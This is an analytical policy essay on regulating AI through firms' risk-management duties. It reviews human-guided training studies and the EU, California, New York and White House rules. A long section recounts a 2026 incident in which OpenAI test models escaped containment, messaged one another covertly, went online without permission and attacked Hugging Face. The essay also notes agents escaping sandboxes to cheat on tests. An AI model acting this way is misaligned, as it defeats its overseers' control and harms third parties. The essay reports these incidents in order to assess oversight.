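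In a hypothetical example, model A relies on the X-ray timestamp and has a classification loss of 0.10 and an attention mismatch of 0.60. Model B relies on the lungs and has a classification loss of 0.15 and an attention mismatch of 0.20. With equal weights, A's total is 0.35 and B's is 0.175, so training favours B although A classifies the training data better. But if *α*, the weight on classification loss, rises above about 0.89, A has the lower total. A firm could therefore add human guidance, give it almost no weight, and truthfully report that it had used the technique.

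The task in the experiment was to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Boyd and colleagues recruited 363 people online, showed them pairs of one real and one synthetic face, and asked them to pick one and highlight the regions that led to their choice. People chose correctly 69.2% of the time. In an earlier study with the same pairs but no highlighting, people did no better than chance. The researchers used the highlighting from correct answers to make maps for 1,821 images. They then trained four common types of image model on those images, ten times each, with and without the human term.

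They tested the models on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 synthetic ones from six generators. One generator, StyleGAN2, had also supplied synthetic faces for the training set, although the paper describes all six as absent from training. They scored each model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a random synthetic face as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

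Human guidance raised the average score in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and generator. The score of DenseNet, a typical model, rose from 0.580 to 0.702 on faces from a generator called ProGAN. Across all generators combined, guided models outperformed models trained conventionally on seven times as much data, although the models with more data did better in a few individual comparisons. Face outlines drawn by software helped less than human maps, which suggests that the human maps did more than teach the models to ignore the background.

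These are real gains from a low base. On one generator, StarGANv2, no guided model did appreciably better than guessing. The experiment supports the claim that human attention can partly make up for scarce data, but it did not produce a detector reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of this evidence comes from one research group at Notre Dame, and Crum has published with its members. The group's later results are mixed. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) returned to the iris task and compared different kinds of human map in the loss. They withheld one of seven kinds of fake or abnormal eye from training, tested the models on that kind, and repeated this for all seven. When set to wrongly reject 1% of genuine eyes, models with ordinary training missed an average of 78% of the eyes of the withheld kind. Hand-drawn maps raised this figure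 slightly, although they came from the same annotation study that had supported the blurring technique. Maps from eye tracking lowered it to between 67% and 70%.

Whether human guidance helps can depend on how it is collected. Dowling and colleagues suggest that people told to mark five regions may have marked unimportant ones to reach that number, and that eye tracking picks up subtle cues that drawing misses. Even the best version failed to detect two-thirds of the unfamiliar fakes and abnormal eyes.

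Evidence from chest X-rays supports guidance less than Coglianese and Crum's example would suggest. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) tried three new forms of guidance that also control the model's map for the wrong answer. On synthetic faces, two of them reached an AUC of 0.651, against 0.602 for the CYBORG method. On X-rays, all three did slightly worse than CYBORG, at about 0.856 against 0.866. The study did not include unguided models, and its X-ray test did not examine how well models transfer to a new kind of data, so it does not show whether guidance would correct a model that had learned to read timestamps.

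Some direct evidence on shortcuts comes from ordinary pictures. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) found that data on where people looked reduced a model's use of shortcuts, though the researchers had trouble matching gaze to the features in an image. Experts also differ in where they look. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) tracked five radiologists reading the same 41 X-rays. Their eye paths correlated only moderately, at 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, so a combined map of their gaze averages over real disagreement.

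### Limits of the experts

Coglianese and Crum acknowledged several of these problems in 2024. Experts' time is expensive, and a firm may cut corners or settle for a training set that is too small. By 2025 they had added that nobody knows how many annotations are enough. An expert's errors also pass into the model, and it can be hard to tell whether a mistake began with the radiologist or the machine. The CYBORG researchers reduced this risk by discarding highlights from wrong answers, which requires an independent source for the right answer.

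The maps are less reliable evidence than they look. Coglianese and Crum cite research in which simple changes to the input data distorted them. Piland and colleagues deliberately trained models whose maps highlighted the edges of the image, which can be done without reducing accuracy. A dishonest firm could produce a map that highlights the lungs while the model uses something else. It therefore seems premature to suggest, as Coglianese and Crum do, that regulators might grant faster approval, or even waivers, for well-documented human guidance.

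They also warned that experts' ability could limit the model's. In 2024 they thought that cases of AI beyond the reach of expert guidance "largely do not currently exist", but that is out of date, at least for physics problems with a definite answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-examined leading models' answers on six published tests and attributed 63% of the apparent failures they audited to errors in the tests. In many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong.

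When people guide only a model's attention, their accuracy does not strictly limit the model's. Annotators who were right 69% of the time still improved the face detectors. But guidance could keep a model from using evidence that experts do not know about. Coglianese and Crum note in the leash paper that AI can find tumours that trained radiologists miss. If some of those tumours are in places where radiologists seldom look, penalising the model for attending to those places could remove its advantage. Guidance therefore makes most sense where data are scarce and experts have good reason to know which evidence matters.

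### From images to language

Coglianese and Crum illustrated their argument with image models but wrote that other kinds of AI, including language models, would "almost surely" benefit. The evidence for this is thin. They cite Ismail and colleagues (2021), whose method covers language and time-series data but uses the model's own saliency scores and no human annotators. The model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* combines language with vision, but its human guidance consists of where radiologists look in an image.

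The CYBORG method also fits language models poorly. It needs a fixed image, one correct label and a map of the regions that support that label. A chatbot writes a long answer word by word, many answers may be acceptable, and the reason for a bad one may not lie in any one part of the user's request. An expert could mark the important clauses in a contract, but that would not cover a general model's other uses.

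Developers already guide language models in a different way, by training them on people's ratings of their answers. This counts as human guidance in Coglianese and Crum's broad sense, so the general idea applies to language models. But the ratings apply to the answer and do not directly correct what the model relied on to produce it. The gains measured on faces and irises cannot be used to predict how well this works, or how much expert input a language model would need.

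### What the law asks for

Coglianese and Crum's legal argument went further than this evidence. They expected that, for high-risk uses, training a model without human oversight "will become impermissible". Their main support was Article 14 of the draft EU AI Act as of late 2023, which allowed providers to ensure human oversight through measures "identified and built, when technically feasible, into the high-risk AI system" before sale. They read this as inviting firms to build human judgement into the model itself.

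The adopted article keeps almost the same phrase but uses it for a different purpose. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the text, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The obvious built-in measures are a stop button and a clear display. The European Commission's *Article 14* page likewise summarises the duty as oversight during operation. The duty will apply to some high-risk systems from December 2027 and to the rest from August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

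Human-guided training could still help a firm comply. If a model attends to the same features as a radiologist, the radiologist may find its output easier to interpret. But Article 14 does not require such training, and a firm can comply in other ways. Other parts of the Act, on risk management and training data, apply more directly to how firms build their models.

By 2025 Coglianese and Crum had softened their position. In the leash paper, they write that management-based regulation would mainly make firms consider human-guided training and explain whether and how they should use it, rather than dictate it. They think human-guided training is most promising when the AI affects safety or rights, experts have distinctive insight, the output must match experts' judgement, or training data are scarce. This position fits their general theory better, because a rule that made every firm use expert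 maps would be technology-based regulation. The iris results show how easily such a rule could prescribe a version that does not work.

A duty to explain is also easier to satisfy on paper than in practice. Langer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Article 14. An auditor can quickly confirm that there is a stop button or a training course, but finding out whether overseers catch errors takes experiments, which may need repeating when the system or its staff change. For human-guided training, an auditor would need to know who supplied the guidance and how much weight it had in the loss. The most informative evidence would be a comparison of the model with an unguided version on data from another source, such as X-rays from a different hospital.

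## AI laws and incidents of 2025 and 2026 as a test of the argument

In the leash paper of May 2025, Coglianese and Crum described management-based regulation as "emerging as the principal approach in new laws". One of their two examples was the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, evaluate and control them, and watch for new ones after sale. The Act also contains guardrails. Article 5 bans some uses, such as social scoring, and Article 10 sets requirements for the statistical properties of training data.

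The other example was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It directed federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of their own AI tools, and an accompanying memorandum called for impact assessments. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese described this approach as built on "people and processes" and predicted that AI governance would be management-based. The order put no binding duties directly on AI companies.

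Both examples are weaker than they were. President Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has postponed Articles 9 and 14 until at least December 2027, though the bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Other rules now matter more for the largest AI developers, including laws that California and New York adopted after the leash paper appeared. Calling those laws management-based is therefore an application of Coglianese's theory rather than a report of his view of them.

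### Duties on the largest developers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. A firm that follows it writes a safety framework, decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but a firm that declines, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026.

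California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above a set amount of computation must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They choose the thresholds and controls themselves. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

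At federal level there is only a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with Trump in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promise only to "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by that date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline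 for finishing their work.

| Rule | Must firms plan? | Must they carry out the plan? | Who checks? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 9, high-risk systems (postponed) | Yes | Yes | Usually the provider first, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Article 55, most capable general models | Yes | Yes | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
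| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | State officials receive reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Yes | The new state office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Promised | Promised | An auditor the firm hires, and its own board | None |

All five follow Coglianese and Crum's assumption that AI firms should both plan and act. They differ far more in who checks that firms do so and in what happens to a firm that neither plans nor acts.

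The accord has a precedent. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) recorded voluntary promises by AI companies to test their models internally and externally. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three years later, the federal government turned to voluntary promises again. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating such promises as permanent could produce a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability.

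### What the fines are worth

In the 2003 penalty model, a firm weighs the cost of a safety measure against the fine multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

Anthropic reported revenue of roughly $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. For a developer earning that much every quarter, or $68 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which such a firm takes in about every eight minutes. If a safety measure cost $50 million, the firm would save money under SB 53 by skipping it, even if it were certain to be caught, unless the state could prove more than 50 separate violations. Under the EU rule, the firm should pay for the measure if it expects more than about a 1 in 40 chance of the maximum fine.

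That threshold is low, but a regulator could still fail to meet it. If only the firm's own engineers know that it skipped the measure, the chance of a fine may be close to zero, in which case a fine of 3% of turnover deters no better than one of $1 million. The EU's figure is also a maximum, so the Commission can impose less, and it is based on the previous year's turnover, which can be far below a fast-growing developer's current revenue.

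Another weakness of SB 53 is that developers partly set the standard that California enforces. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. The National Academies committee gave the same warning about firms that set their own safety targets. The accord imposes no fines, so it relies on firms that already find safety worth the cost, or that fear bad publicity, lawsuits or a stricter law.

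### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, though nobody had told them to. Much of OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concerns management.

The first warning came about two months before the attack. In May, models in training that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another, and some models reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 5 July, after the models' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the people leading the response either did not know about the messages or did not grasp their significance. Their staff closed a known weakness, withdrew exposed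 credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.

Under HACCP, a food processor would also have had to remove the cause. OpenAI had repaired the service without addressing why its models were misusing it. By 8 July the models had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in its continuing page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it at first understood the Hugging Face attack primarily as a security issue.

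The tests were also badly planned. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses for released products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. The models rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another during the attack came from those 198. If OpenAI had considered what a persistent model would do with an apparently impossible task, and had told the models when to stop, it might have removed much of the motive for the attack.

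Detection was slow as well. The intrusion into Hugging Face began around 11 July, and the company announced it on 16 July. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and it disclosed its role on 21 July. The models had obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

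According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the outside research institute METR found that about 700 agents (copies of models working on their own) had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI's incident was one of several. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) mention attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of experiments that had gone wrong. That total is a poor measure of severity, because an attempt to cheat on a test and a break-in at another company could each count as one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause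 investigations* adds that Anthropic had reported agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

### Two ways to read it

A critic of management-based regulation could cite the attack as evidence that internal processes are not enough. OpenAI had a security team, a monitoring system and a procedure for incidents, and hundreds of its agents still attacked another company for days. On this view, requiring every developer to have such processes would make little difference.

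A defender could answer that OpenAI had a duty to plan but hardly anyone could check the plan. SB 53 had been in force for six months, so California already required OpenAI to publish and follow a framework that covered the internal use of its models. But no law required an independent audit of that framework, and the Commission's power to enforce the EU duties began 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The broader claim that nobody outside had made OpenAI run these processes properly, or had checked that it did, is a weaker defence because it is only partly right.

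It is less clear that an audit would have prevented the attack. The break-in came only about six weeks after unauthorised internet access was first seen, so an annual audit could easily have missed the whole episode. An auditor might have done more good beforehand by asking who must be told when a model goes online without permission, and whether that person can stop the tests. Those are ordinary management questions, and OpenAI's account suggests it lacked good answers. The incident therefore counts against self-policing more than against management-based regulation, but it also shows that the regulation would need to be fairly specific about how problems are escalated and tests are stopped.

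Two proposals go in that direction. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent investigators examine the causes of the most serious ones, which resembles the central reporting system that Coglianese and Crum suggested. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI experiments. Protocols that prescribed particular kinds of containment would be technology-based regulation and would soon be out of date. They could still be worthwhile for a narrow activity whose danger is now well known, such as testing a model's ability to hack.

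### Does the EU Act cover tests?

The EU's AI Act may not cover the tests that went wrong. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on models before they go on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think this exemption applies to the companies' tests. Their argument is a serious one, because the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

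Article 55, however, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Including development would have little effect if the Act exempted everything before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took some part in the attack. If it was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exemption for tests of that model.

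The narrow reading fits the wording on testing before release, while the broad one fits the purpose of Article 55. Until the Commission or a court chooses between them, a developer has some reason to give less weight to the 3% fine for failures inside its laboratories.

SB 53 avoids this problem by covering internal use, but its reporting duty also has a gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anybody, so California's right to a report would probably depend on whether the models' conduct counted as deception.

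### Who could judge the plans

The most damaging objection to management-based regulation of AI may be that firms can hide what only they know. For two months, outsiders had no way to learn that OpenAI's models were misusing the company's systems, and they might never have found out if the models had attacked only OpenAI. Forced disclosure helps only if someone can tell when it is incomplete. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives regulators a source the firm does not control, and METR's findings suggest how much an investigator with access can add. But METR investigated after the attack had become public, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed. A legal right of access would be a better answer because it would not depend on the firm's goodwill.

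Access is of little use to officials who cannot understand what the firm hands over. Meat inspectors often could not judge a hazard analysis, and a training run is harder to judge than a meat plant. In his essay on the executive order, Coglianese called its provisions for recruiting technical staff the "bedrock" of AI governance, since standards do little without people able to enforce them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency, but in 2023 Coglianese preferred to strengthen existing regulators. For the few companies that build the largest models, a single specialised team seems more realistic, because every agency would otherwise compete for the same scarce experts. Existing agencies could still oversee AI in cars or hospitals.

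Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose using a market to supply the expertise. In *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026), they describe a scheme in which a government sets the results it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those results, and audits them. AI firms must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which may write rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations. Competition should encourage regulators to invent better tools. For instance, a regulator of banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI.

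Hadfield and Clark argue that their model goes further than management-based regulation. It addresses two problems: governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules, and leaving the details to industry takes choices about values away from elected bodies. A private regulator in their model has far more power than the third-party auditor Coglianese and Crum envisage, and it answers to the government for results.

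Somebody still has to measure the results. Coglianese and Lazer recommended management-based regulation for industries where this is hard, and Hadfield and Clark would have the government measure results for each private regulator instead of each firm. That can help with frequent harms, because a government can compare accident or fraud rates across all of a regulator's clients. It helps much less with rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one may both go years without one, and firms would meanwhile have a reason to choose the lax regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this through licensing and audits, which also require skilled officials, though perhaps fewer. They accept that the model will not suit every case.

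Their scheme at least provides an answer to the question of who audits the AI auditors, which Desai (2026) raises about the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so it could gain from accreditation rules, but the question is fair, because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, with no deadline for finishing, has little reason to deliver bad news.

### Small firms and unknown harms

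Compliance costs burden small firms most. SB 53 therefore reserves its main planning duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the accord covers only six very large companies. This protects small competitors, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a common view that openly available models are three to six months behind the most advanced closed ones. If so, smaller organisations could soon run models as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Basing the duties on what a model can do would match them more closely to the risk, and small developers that have to comply could be given public help.

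Coglianese and Crum answer the objection that nobody can plan for unknown harms by saying that a management duty at least makes the firm keep looking for them. The attack supports them up to a point. Safety researchers had worried for years about models escaping their test environments, and OpenAI's staff saw early signs of it in May. The company needed a rule that unexplained behaviour stops the test until someone understands it, and it could have followed that rule without predicting the route the models would take. Such a rule works only for surprises that can be detected early and are small enough to survive, so it does not protect against a first failure that is catastrophic.

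### A power to block

For that last kind of risk, a duty to plan may be too weak however large the fine for breaking it, because the fine would come after the catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law under which the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their laboratories. They might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

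Most of that list is management-based regulation with stronger checks, and the leash paper already allows a regulator to require firms to get their plans approved in dangerous cases. Blocking goes further because the government can reject the activity itself, however well the firm has planned it. A good reason to give a government that decision is the race MacCarthy and Beier describe, in which each developer fears a permanent loss if it slows down alone. Even a firm that concludes from its own analysis that it should stop has a strong motive to continue. A rule that applied to every developer in a country would weaken that motive, although foreign competitors would remain.

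To use a power to block a model's release fairly, a regulator would need to define how much danger is too much. That is the kind of performance standard Coglianese and Crum consider hard to write for general models. It may be feasible for some dangers, since developers already test how well their models can hack. But OpenAI was running such a test when it lost control of its models, and a power to block only releases would not have prevented that.
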